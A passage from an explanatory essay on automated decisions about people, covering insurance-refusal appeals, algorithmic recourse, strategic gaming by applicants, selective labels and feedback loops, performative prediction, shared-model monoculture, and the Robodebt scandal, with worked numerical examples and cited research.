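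Automatic appeal is the only remedy in the table that makes wrong refusals unprofitable. Medicare Advantage has a partial version, in which a case goes to an independent reviewer whenever the insurer rejects an appeal. The other kinds of insurance in KFF's analysis lack this step and have lower overturn rates. The rate is 67% for Medicare Advantage, 47% for Medicaid managed care and 43% for plans from the federal insurance marketplace. The inspector general has suggested that insurers review their refusals more carefully when they expect an outsider to see them. This is plausible, although the three groups also differ in their patients and treatments.

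Under the Medicare Advantage rule, the patient still has to make the first appeal. At a hypothetical $300 per review, reviewing all 4.1 million refusals from 2024 would cost about $1.2 billion, and reviewers would wrongly reverse some correct refusals. It would be more sensible to start by reviewing decisions that stop care already under way, because those patients may be too ill to appeal.

Paying contractors a flat fee per request would remove their direct interest in refusing. But the insurer could still replace a contractor that approved too many requests, and a contractor that earns the same for every case profits by rushing. An institution could instead base part of the fee on a check of approvals and refusals, deducting the same amount for a wrong approval as for a wrong refusal. Its own employees need the same protection, so it should not discipline them for departing from a prediction.

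Since March 2026, insurers in several public programmes have had to publish the percentages of requests they refuse and of refusals they reverse. KFF points out that they do not have to publish the number of appeals, so an insurer that reports reversing 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none. They also do not have to separate the figures by treatment, so an insurer could hide frequent refusals of nursing care among thousands of routine scans that it always approves. A proposed federal rule would require the numbers but not the breakdown by treatment.

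The overturn rate can also mislead, because an insurer that readily corrects its mistakes looks worse than one that rejects valid appeals. Publishing the results of independent reviews alongside the insurer's own would make it harder to look good this way.

Software may increase appeals without any new law. The Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026) describes Amy Smith, a teacher with bile duct cancer whose insurer repeatedly refused to cover a liver transplant. She got it approved with the help of Claimable, a company that uses AI to write appeal letters. If such help became common, smaller penalties would be enough to deter wrong refusals.

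### Careless approvals and meritless appeals

An institution can also respond to these remedies by approving too much. Suppose they made each wrong refusal cost the insurer 4,000 dollars, while each correct refusal still saved it 1,000. The insurer would then do best financially by approving any treatment with more than a one-in-five chance of being justified. This might be reasonable for a cheap and harmless treatment, but unnecessary surgery can injure patients, and everyone's premiums or taxes pay for it. Insurers defend prior authorization as a check on overtreatment, and the Los Angeles Times cites an estimate that overtreatment costs as much as 100 billion dollars a year. That is a reason to check requests, but it does not justify letting insurers keep the savings from wrong refusals.

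High costs per appeal have a similar effect. If an insurer must spend 300 dollars to contest an appeal, it may be cheaper to pay any claim below that amount, whether or not the claim is valid.

Rewards for winning can attract people who appeal as a business. Under the No Surprises Act, US doctors and insurers take disputes over certain bills to independent arbitrators. TechTarget's *Judge dismisses No Surprises Act lawsuit against HaloMD* reports large backlogs and high costs, and says arbitrators found almost a fifth of disputes ineligible. One company, HaloMD, brought 22% of all disputes in the second quarter of 2025 and won 82% of its cases. The insurer Anthem alleged that nearly half of the disputes HaloMD and its clients had brought against it were ineligible, but the judge ruled that the Act did not let her review the results. HaloMD may have won so often because its cases were good,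 or because the process favours doctors, as Commonwealth Fund research suggests.

Penalties could create the same problem if they went to the person appealing. If she stood to receive a 23,625-dollar penalty on top of a 1,000-dollar treatment, even an appeal with a 5% chance of success would be worth about 1,230 dollars. The penalty should therefore go to a public fund, ideally one that the regulator cannot spend on itself, and the person should receive the treatment or payment and compensation for the losses the refusal caused.

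## Telling people how to get a better decision

An appeal cannot help someone whom the institution refused correctly. Suppose Daniel applies to Aisha's bank with debt payments of 1,900 a month and a monthly income of 4,000. These figures were wrong in Aisha's file, but they are accurate for Daniel. He has nothing to correct, but he can use recourse, which is advice on what to change before he applies again. If he reduces his debt payments by just over 460 a month, the ratio of his debt payments to his income will fall below the bank's target of 36%.

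This advice is easy to find because it involves one ratio. A model with dozens of features allows thousands of possible changes, most of them useless or far too difficult, so researchers have treated recourse as a search for the easiest change that gets a person across the threshold.

### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for an altered version of a person's data, x′, that gets the desired score y′ while staying as close as possible to the real data x. They choose x′ to minimise

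λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the model and d measures distance. The first term penalises missing the target score, and the computer raises λ until the miss is negligible. The distance is

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

which adds up the changes in all the features after dividing each by its median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical gap between a person's value and the median. This formula tends to change only one or two features, so the result is easy to explain.

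The choice of distance strongly affects the advice. Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With an unadjusted distance, one student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at 4. With the formula above, the same student needed only a better exam score. For two black students, however, the suggested changes included being white, which is useful evidence of discrimination but not advice anyone can follow.

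Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore limit the search to things a person can do. Their problem is to

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x),

where a is a set of changes and A(x) contains the changes open to someone with data x. Age is not open to change, education can only go up, and nobody can hold half a credit card. For linear models, which add up weighted features, their method finds the cheapest change or proves that there is none.

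An institution can run this search for everyone it refuses, to see who has no route to approval and whose route is hardest. Ustun and colleagues measured difficulty in percentiles, so a difficulty of 0.20 means that a person must move at least one feature by 20 percentiles. Using records of 30,000 credit card customers, they trained nine versions of a model that differed in how strongly the training discouraged the use of many features. Accuracy barely varied, but the median difficulty for people who had a route ranged from 0.20 to 0.39, and some versions left people with no route at all. Those people were blocked by a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted, and changing "ever" to "recently" would let them qualify eventually.

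In another of their experiments, leaving people under 35 out of the training data raised the median cost for young adults from 0.14 to 0.66. An accuracy figure for the whole population could easily hide this.

### Following the effects of an action

Both of these methods treat features as if a person could change one and hold the rest still. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a home buyer with a salary of 75,000 and savings of 25,000. The lender approves her if

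salary + 5 × savings ≥ 225,000.

Her total is 200,000, which is 25,000 too low, so she could qualify with a salary of 100,000 or savings of 30,000. But suppose that people like her save 30% of their salary. Each extra 1 of salary then adds 1 to her total directly and 1.5 through savings, so a raise of 25,000/2.5 = 10,000 is enough.

The causal version of the search looks for the cheapest set of actions, A, and works out what they would lead to:

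minimise cost(A; x) subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x) and x′ = F_A(F⁻¹(x)).

Here h is the decision and F is a set of equations describing how the features depend on one another. The calculation of x′ has three steps:

1. Find what is particular to this person (F⁻¹). The 30% rule predicts savings of 22,500 on her salary, so she has 2,500 more than expected.
2. Put the action into the equations (F_A). Her salary becomes 85,000.
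3. Calculate the rest. Her savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000, and her total is 85,000 + 140,000 = 225,000.

The equations leave out time. She would need a year on the higher salary to save the extra 3,000.

In a test on German credit records, the older approach's advice to a 32-year-old man was to wait six years, while the causal approach's was to wait one year and borrow 800 less. Across 50 refused applicants, the older advice required 39% more effort on average with one type of model and 65% more with another. Karimi and colleagues chose how to measure effort and estimated the equations from the data, so these figures show how much effort causal knowledge could save if it were correct.

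Institutions rarely have such knowledge. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. It also describes a later method that finds advice that will probably work and requires only knowledge of which features affect which. Wachter and colleagues defend leaving causes out, because accurate causal models are hard to build and people can check their files for errors without one. This defence is good in Aisha's case but weaker in Daniel's, because he has to act on the advice.

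### Why good advice can fail

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes an applicant who learns that a higher income would get him a loan. He finds a better-paid job, but changing jobs resets his length of employment, which the model also counts, so the lender refuses him again. The advice left out length of employment because he didn't need to change it to get the loan.

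A feature may also improve an applicant's chances only up to a point. A model might favour people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have stayed five, so an applicant who takes longer than planned to meet another condition could pass the four-year mark without knowing that it hurts their chances.

The distance formula does not measure how hard a change would be for Daniel. It might treat a year in the job as equivalent to 5,000 of extra income using one lender's data, and 10,000 using another's. He might also have reasons to change jobs that matter more to him than a loan, such as better health insurance. And if several changes would work, the lender decides which to mention. Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender could steer a borrower towards the interest rate that earns the lender most, when a different change would have qualified her for a cheaper loan.

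Advice can also go out of date. Suppose Daniel spends two years reducing his debts to the 36% target, but the bank has since retrained its model and now requires 33%, so he has to clear another 120 a month. Wachter and colleagues propose that the law treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that the bank must approve anyone who makes the recommended changes. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, instead search for advice that would still work under the worst of a range of plausible future models.

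Under robust advice, Daniel would aim for 33% from the start. He would then bear the burden of a model change that might never happen, whereas a promise puts that burden on the bank, which controls the model. A promise with an end date seems fairer for ordinary retraining. It could cover only the conditions the bank named and apply only if the rest of his file stayed the same, so the bank would not have to lend to him if he lost his job.

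### Gaming and improvement

Daniel could also meet the target by borrowing from his brother to pay off a loan. The credit bureau would not see the new debt, so his ratio would fall even though he owed as much as before. This is gaming, which changes the score but not the outcome it is meant to predict. Paying off the loan from his earnings would be improvement, because it would make him more likely to repay a mortgage.

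Methods that search only for a better score can recommend changes whether or not they improve the outcome the score is meant to predict. One list of changes that Ustun and colleagues generated for a 28-year-old included going from 11 open credit lines to 12, and it is hard to see how that would make anyone a safer borrower.

Research on strategic classification studies how to make decisions about people who respond to the rule. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule f, and a Contestant, who may then change her features from x to y at a cost c(x, y). She chooses y to maximise

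f(y) − c(x, y),

where f is 1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal. Going from refusal to acceptance gains her 2, so she makes the change only if it costs less than that. The Jury tries to classify her correctly by her original features. In their example, a school finds that pupils from homes with many books do well, and parents respond by filling the attic with books that nobody reads.

This model treats every change as gaming, even when a parent buys the books and reads them to her child. An institution that wants to encourage improvement has to compare how much effort improving and gaming each take. Suppose an applicant needs 2 more points. Adding one unit of savings takes 4 units of effort and opening a new credit card takes 1. Each adds 2 points, so she opens the card. The bank can change her choice by reducing the card's weight, which is the number of points it adds.

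| Weight of a card | Cards needed | Cost of cards | Cost of saving | Her cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Card |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Cards |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Equal |
| 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 4 | Saving |

If the weight is w, and we ignore that cards come in whole numbers, she needs 2/w cards at a total cost of 2/w. She prefers saving when 2/w > 4, which means w < 0.5. The bank may lose some accuracy by cutting the weight, because the number of cards may have been informative about people who weren't trying to influence their score.

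Reweighting does not always work. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows when it can, with the example of a class graded on a test and homework. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 marks to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. If only one of the two counted, students would gain more from the shortcut than from studying. But if the teacher counts both equally, an hour of studying adds 4 marks in total and an hour of either shortcut adds only 3.

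A student would need 2/3 of an hour of cheating and 2/3 of an hour of copying, or 4/3 hours in total, to get the same marks as from an hour of studying. If studying added only 1 mark to each piece of work, cheating and copying would take 2/3 of an hour in total, and no grading scheme that rewards higher marks could make studying the best choice. The teacher would have to make cheating harder or grade something else. Similarly, if Daniel can borrow money for a week more easily than he can save it, the bank can't make saving his best choice by changing the weight it gives his bank balance. It could use his average balance over a year instead.

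In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2023) propose recommending only actions that make the predicted outcome itself more likely. Such advice may also stay valid for longer. If thousands of applicants open credit cards to raise their scores, the bank will eventually find that cards no longer predict repayment and stop counting them in applicants' favour. For this reason, *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König and colleagues, 2025) favours actions that change causes of the outcome over those that change features merely associated with it.

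### Who pays for defences against gaming

An institution can also defend itself by raising its threshold. Suppose applicants deserve a loan if their true score is at least 50, getting the loan is worth ten hours of effort to them, and faking each extra point takes one hour. With a threshold of 50, everyone from 41 to 49 fakes the difference and gets in. If the bank raises the threshold to 59, an applicant at 49 would have to spend ten hours faking points for a loan worth ten hours to her, so she doesn't bother. The bank now accepts exactly the applicants who deserve loans, but an applicant at 50 has to fake nine points to get one. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a similar example, in which the threat of gaming forces fully qualified people to make an extra effort.

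In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) call the cost to qualified people the social burden. They prove that, in their model, an institution that defends itself in this way can gain only by increasing that burden.

The burden is heavier for people who find it harder to change their scores. If each point takes a poorer applicant two hours, she will fake at most four, so she needs a true score of 55 to reach 59. The bank therefore refuses deserving people in her group whose true scores are between 50 and 54. If it lowers the threshold to 57, it still refuses those between 50 and 52, and it accepts undeserving applicants from the richer group with true scores of 48 and 49. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2019) reports the same pattern. It also reports cases in which subsidising the poorer group's efforts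 left both groups worse off and benefited only the institution, which could respond by raising its threshold.

Reweighting can also affect applicants unequally. If a unit of savings costs a poorer applicant 12 instead of 4, she will prefer opening cards unless their weight is below 2/12, or about 0.17. When the bank cuts the weight to 0.2, the richer applicant starts saving at a cost of 4, but the poorer one opens ten cards at a cost of 10, which is more gaming than she did before the cut.

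Keeping the rule secret does not solve this problem. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) considers applicants who must estimate an unpublished rule from data, such as what they observe about other people. Someone whose friends all have mortgages can do this better than someone whose friends have none, so secrecy may protect the bank mainly from people with few connections.

A bank also can't always compute the ideal rule. Hardt and colleagues give fast methods for some kinds of cost, but they prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also describes finding the best such rule as computationally intractable. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) identifies which linear rules reward the right kind of effort when features affect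 one another, but finds that computing them can be difficult even when applicants know the rule and how the features are connected.

### When recourse makes predictions worse

Even when people honestly improve, a model can make more mistakes. In *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, Fokkema and colleagues (2023) compare a model's expected error with and without recourse, and count recourse as harmful if it raises the error.

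Suppose a bank lends to anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, and it has refused 100 people whose true chance is 20%. It is wrong about the 20 who would have repaid. All 100 then follow the bank's advice and raise their true chance to 55%. The bank approves them and 45 default, so its mistakes have more than doubled. This happens because the bank recommends the easiest change that would get each person approved, which moves them just past the threshold, where the outcome is least certain.

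The bank may still have been right to give the advice. If it gains 1 from each repaid loan and loses 1 on each default, it earns 10 from these 100 applicants, whereas it earned nothing when it refused them. Of the 100, 55 now have a loan they can repay. The other 45 may be worse off than if the bank had refused them again, which is a stronger objection to the advice than the error rate.

If the applicants had gamed the score instead, their true chance of repaying would still be 20%. The bank would approve them all, 80 would default, and it would lose 60. Advice that raised their true chance to 85% would reduce the defaults to 15, but each person would have to do much more to get a loan. The bank could tell people both targets, the one for approval and the one at which borrowers seldom default, and let them decide how much risk to take.

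### Steering people by a score

Recourse seems to support Daniel's agency because it gives him information he can use or ignore. But to recommend the change that suits him best, the bank would need to know about his health, family and plans. Collecting that information would invade his privacy, which is part of his autonomy. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox. People tell such things to their lawyers, who have to act in their clients' interest, but a bank has no such duty.

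The bank can avoid most of the problem by offering several ways to get a better decision. If Daniel is caring for a parent, he can choose to reduce his debts instead of working longer hours, without telling the bank why.

Setting weights to change people's behaviour needs further justification. Teachers may design a test to make students study, since students take the class to learn. A bank's legitimate interest in Daniel is mostly in whether he will repay, so it can reasonably reward him more for saving than for opening cards. It has a weaker case for rewarding him for staying in a job he dislikes. People who stay in their jobs may repay more often, but they had their own reasons for staying, and Daniel may be no more likely to repay if he stays only to raise his score.

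A score can also change how people behave without anyone giving advice. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's concern about a child welfare tool that counted a family's past use of public services, including food stamps and public housing, towards its risk score. Parents who knew this had a reason to refuse help that their children needed. Even an institution that never tells people how to improve their scores should therefore check what behaviour its score encourages, and remove a feature like this one if the harm from that behaviour outweighs the benefit of the extra accuracy.

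A model that used only features people cannot change would prevent both such steering and gaming, but it would leave people no way to get a better decision. Ustun and colleagues discuss models that use defendants' age and criminal record to predict whether they will reoffend. They argue that clearing the record should be enough to change the prediction, because otherwise the model would classify some people as likely to reoffend based on their age alone.

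## Decisions that distort the data they rely on

If Daniel gives up after his refusal, his bank will never find out whether he would have repaid a mortgage. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the outcome a model tries to predict, and a lender sees it only for people it has approved. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the problem also makes new systems hard to test, because the test data come from the same decisions the new system is supposed to improve.

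### Refusals that leave no trace

Suppose a bank approves 800 of 1,000 applicants and 760 of those 800 repay. The bank knows it was right about 95% of the people it approved, but it can't tell from its records how many of the 200 it refused would have repaid. If 20 would have, it decided 94% of all the cases correctly, but if 120 would have, it decided only 84% correctly.

Retraining the model on newer loans may not help, because the newer data have the same gap. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, simulated a lender that retrained its model over 12 rounds of applications. One group made up 15% of applicants, but the lender's first training data included only members of the group who had defaulted. The model never approved anyone from the group, whereas a model that started with representative data approved 59% of them. The first model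 also looked more accurate in the lender's own data than it was. The chance that it scored a random borrower who repays above a random borrower who defaults, a common measure of accuracy, was 0.80 in that data but only 0.67 among applicants in general.

A temporary decision can also distort the data that later decisions rely on. A bank that raises its threshold for approving loans during a recession may stop lending to a group, and then have no new data that would lead it to start again. About 26 million people in the US have a similar problem because they have no credit history. Lenders require a record of repayment, so these people can't get the loans they need to build one.

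Lenders sometimes estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid and add these guesses to the training data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) found that this improved models only modestly. Correcting the lender's estimate of its model's accuracy helped more, raising profit by about 8% when the lender used the corrected estimate to decide how many applicants to accept.

### A loop in benefit inspections

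In a feedback loop, a system's decisions change the data used for its later decisions. Suppose Rosa's agency divides claimants into groups A and B, and 5% of the claims in each contain an error. Each day the agency checks 100 claims, all from the group with more errors on record, and finds five errors. The records start at 11 errors for A and 10 for B, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

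| After | Errors on record, A | Errors on record, B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| 1 day | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| 5 days | 36 | 10 | 78% |
| 10 days | 61 | 10 | 86% |

All 50 new errors are real, and the prediction that group A will produce more of them comes true every day. If the agency had divided its checks equally, its records would show 36 errors in group A and 35 in group B. A claimant in group A could complain that the agency never looks for the same error in group B, but she would find this hard to challenge because the agency is right about the error in her claim.

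Predictive policing software can create the same loop when it uses crime records to decide where police should go. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested an algorithm published by the company PredPol on drug crime records from Oakland, California. The American Mathematical Society reports that, by Lum and Isaac's estimate, people used drugs at about the same rate across the city, but some neighbourhoods had about 200 times more drug arrests than areas outside them. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

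This was a simulation, and PredPol said it avoided predicting drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. The Markup (2021) reports that PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and found similar arrest rates for people of colour whether software or human analysts chose the locations. That suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, who may have relied on equally distorted records.

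Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed the loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In their model, police choose one of two areas at random each day, with odds proportional to each area's recorded crime. If the true crime rates are 10% and 11%, the police eventually go only to the second area. If the rates are equal, each area's long-run share of police visits depends on the starting records and luck. With starting records of 11 and 10 crimes, the first area's share could plausibly settle anywhere from 32% to 73%. Adding crimes that residents report reduces the distortion but does not remove it.

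Their correction is to discard a larger share of the crimes that police discover in the places they visit most. Suppose police spend 90 days in one area and 10 in another, and find one crime a day in each. The software discards 90% of the 90 records from the first area and 10% of the 10 records from the second, which leaves nine from each. In simulations, this brought the predictions close to the true crime rates. But Ensign and colleagues assume that police discover crimes, and residents report them, in proportion to how often crimes happen, and warn that the correction may fail otherwise.

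The correction would also fail at Rosa's agency if used alone. Group A receives all the checks, so the agency would discard every new record from A and would have none from B. The records would stay at 11 and 10, and all the checks would still go to A.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction can also change what people go on to do. If a bank thinks a borrower is likely to default and charges her more interest, the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using those settings. An institution that keeps retraining its model chooses

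θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ),

where Z is a person's features and outcome, ℓ is the loss (a penalty for wrong predictions) and E is the average. The model has reached a stable point if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same settings.

Suppose 6% of a group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate. The bank charges more interest for each percentage point of default risk it predicts, and the extra interest raises the actual default rate by 0.4 points. The bank first predicts 6%, and 8.4% default. It retrains its model on that result and predicts 8.4%, and about 9.4% default. If the bank keeps retraining, the predicted and actual rates both approach 10%, where they are equal.

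Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. The three terms are:

- **ε, sensitivity:** the most the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's settings. The shift is measured by how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.
- **γ, strong convexity:** the least curvature the loss can have. A high γ means that the penalty rises steeply as the settings move away from the best ones.
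- **β, smoothness:** the fastest that the slope of the loss can change as the settings or data change.

Each retraining then changes the settings by at most εβ/γ times as much as the one before, so the changes shrink if this ratio is below 1. In the example, ε is 0.4, and the bank's squared-error loss makes γ and β both 2. The ratio is therefore 0.4, and the successive changes are 2.4 points, 0.96, 0.38 and so on.

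If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In an extreme case, claimants all report their earnings honestly when the agency predicts widespread cheating and checks everyone, but all cheat when it predicts honesty and stops checking, so its predictions would alternate for ever. The condition is less strict if the model causes only part of the change in the data. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), ε can be twice as large if the model causes half of it, although outside events can then move the stable point. Many modern models, including most neural networks, do not have a strongly convex loss, so this proof does not cover them.

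A stable model can still be harmful. At the stable point, the bank predicts that 10% of the group will default, and 10% do, so its predictions are perfectly calibrated. But in a group of 1,000 borrowers, the extra interest caused 40 of the 100 defaults. The bank cannot discover this by retraining the model, because it has no data on what would have happened at the ordinary rate.

A stable model may not be accurate. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under further conditions, a stable model's settings lie within a certain distance of the settings with the least error. But that distance can be large, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable settings can be those with the greatest error, even when retraining converges to them.

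### Refused everywhere

The record of the old car loan in Aisha's file came from a credit bureau, which sends the same record to every bank that asks. If she applies to five banks, she may receive five refusals and have to win five appeals. Each refusal may also seem to confirm the others, although all five rest on one mistake.

A shared model can have the same effect even if everyone's data are correct. Suppose ten banks each wrongly refuse 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten refuse a given good applicant is about one in ten million. If they all use one model with the same error rate, the chance is 20%. Creel and Hellman, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral problem by itself, but becomes one when the same algorithm, or several trained on the same data, shuts a person out of a wide range of opportunities.

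The same people can get bad outcomes from several institutions even when those institutions use different models. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that models with the same training data reliably concentrated bad outcomes on the same people. Results were mixed for models adapted from one large general-purpose model, and depended on how developers had adapted it.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the first large study of real hiring software, examined about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games and reuses the results for up to 330 days. Employers shared 42 of its models, but even different models often rejected the same people. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. The models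 rejected 42% of applications on average, so if their decisions had been unrelated, roughly 0.02% of these applicants would have been rejected every time.

Some of the repeated rejection may reflect real differences between applicants, because the study did not test whether the rejections were correct. Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and repeated rejection was no more common than chance would predict. But the researchers had designed those applications to be similarly attractive, so the applications lacked many of the differences that might lead several employers to reject the same real person.

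Applying for more positions would make applicants less likely to be rejected everywhere. In a simulation with 939 of the real applicants, each received recommendations from at least 52 of 495 models. But they would have had to apply for about 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared models exclude more people from work. If three people compete for two jobs, one won't get a job, whether or not the employers use the same ranking. A shared model affects only who is left out. This is a good argument about jobs, at least where employers fill every vacancy, but it doesn't apply to loans. A bank can lend to everyone above its threshold, so when a shared model wrongly refuses Aisha a mortgage, it doesn't necessarily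 go to someone else.

Hedden and Raghavan are more convinced by the objection that a shared model tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate, so that employers learn less about unusual ones. With separate models, one employer might hire such a candidate and discover that she does well. A single model leaves the selective labels problem in place across the whole market.

### Ways to break a loop

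| Method | What it can fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random approvals | Missing outcomes for refused people | Slow progress for small groups |
| Random checks | Missing records for people the agency ignores | Raw totals that are still uneven |
| Reweighting | Uneven numbers of checks or approvals | Groups with no data at all |
| Pausing retraining | New distortions entering the model | Distortions already in it |
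| Sending corrections to every recipient | Copies of a wrong record | Faults in a shared model |

Suppose Rosa's agency chooses 20 of its 100 daily checks at random, ten from each group, and sends the other 80 to group A. After ten days it has found 45 errors in 900 checks of A and five in 100 checks of B. The error rate is 5% in both groups, but the totals on record, now 56 for A and 15 for B, still make A look worse. The agency therefore needs to compare errors per check, a simple form of reweighting.

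Reweighting loans is harder. A bank can give extra weight to the few approved borrowers who resemble the people it usually refuses, but only if it has approved some and knows why. If a loan officer made exceptions for applicants he had met and trusted, those borrowers may be more reliable than others with the same records. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections of this kind often fail.

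Pausing retraining gives an institution time to examine its data, but it may not stop the loop. If the agency froze its system on the first day, all the checks would still go to group A.

When Aisha's credit bureau deletes the car loan, it should tell every bank that received the record. Article 19 of the GDPR already requires institutions to pass on corrections, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Banks that refused her because of the mistake should then reconsider, which the article does not require. Shared systems have an advantage, because a vendor can repair a faulty model for all its customers at once.

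### The cost and ethics of choosing at random

Random approvals cost money because the applicants a lender would refuse tend to default more often. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes a German lender that granted 1,967 small loans without scoring the applicants. These borrowers defaulted 1.7 times as often as its normal borrowers. The lender usually accepted about 69% of applicants, so if this group was typical, the people it would have refused defaulted about 3.2 times as often as those it would have accepted.

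Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 people a year and gives 1% of them a small loan. If 30 of the 100 default at a cost of 1,500 each, and the other 70 bring in 200 each, the trial costs 31,000. The bank learns that probably about 60% to 78% of the people it refuses would repay. It learns much less about small groups. If 1% of the people refused belong to an overlooked group, the bank can expect to make one loan a year to that group, and it would need many more to change its model.

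The bank could instead make more of these loans to the groups it knows least about. Recourse can also bring in new data, because the bank learns whether people who follow its advice and qualify repay their loans. In one of Chien and colleagues' simulations, recourse raised the overlooked group's approval rate from zero to 42%, compared with 15% for random approvals. But the simulation assumed that everyone followed the advice and that following it made them more likely to repay.

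The people who receive random loans bear some of the risk. Chien and colleagues point out that they may take the offer as a sign that the bank expects them to repay, and then damage their credit record by defaulting. The bank should tell them that they did not meet its usual standard and let them decline. It should also limit what they can lose by defaulting, although if they could lose nothing, fewer might repay and the results would be less useful. Small loans suit such a trial better than mortgages, because someone who defaults on a mortgage can lose her home.

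Randomising also treats identical people differently. If Daniel's neighbour has the same record and wins the draw, Daniel may ask why the bank refused him. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) defends lotteries using the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, which holds that everyone with a claim to something scarce should have a chance of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan reply that when some people have stronger claims, fairness may require giving them the resource. Broome's argument works best when applicants are nearly equal and there is not enough for everyone, as when many similar families apply for a few flats. For a bank with money to lend, the better justification is that a small trial may reveal people it has been refusing by mistake.

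Random checks are easier to justify if each one is brief and payments continue in the meantime. They place a small burden on honest claimants, but the agency's existing method already burdens honest claimants in group A. Randomly refusing loans or stopping benefits to see what happens would be much harder to defend, because the institution would be denying people money that, on its own evidence, they should have.

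## Using appeals to correct and test the whole system

Random checks reveal some of an institution's mistakes and successful appeals reveal others, but neither helps much if the institution corrects only the individual case. In Australia, a tribunal ruled hundreds of times against the government's way of calculating debts, and the government kept using it.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, Australia's automated search for overpaid benefits, ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. It averaged people's yearly income from tax records into fortnightly amounts and compared these with the income they had reported each fortnight while claiming benefits. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims $600 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $150, so she is entitled to the full $600 while she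 earns nothing. Averaging gives her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, which cuts her entitlement by $425. She therefore appears to owe $5,525 for the 13 fortnights she claimed.

The government charged the debt to people who could not explain the difference and took the money from their benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, which required officials to use people's actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and claimed that the way income was assessed would not change.

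People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which decides cases afresh and can overrule a department. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* quotes Bill Shorten, then the responsible minister, telling Parliament that the tribunal had rejected averaging in 424 cases and that the government had appealed none of them. Shorten was attacking his political opponents, but he took the count from a royal commission. The Federal Court also refers to many such decisions.

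Each tribunal ruling bound the department only in that case, so the department could cancel one person's debt and keep averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal's first-level hearings were private. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the commission's finding that an appeal by the department would have made the cases public. The department avoided publicity and a ruling from a higher body by accepting its defeats.

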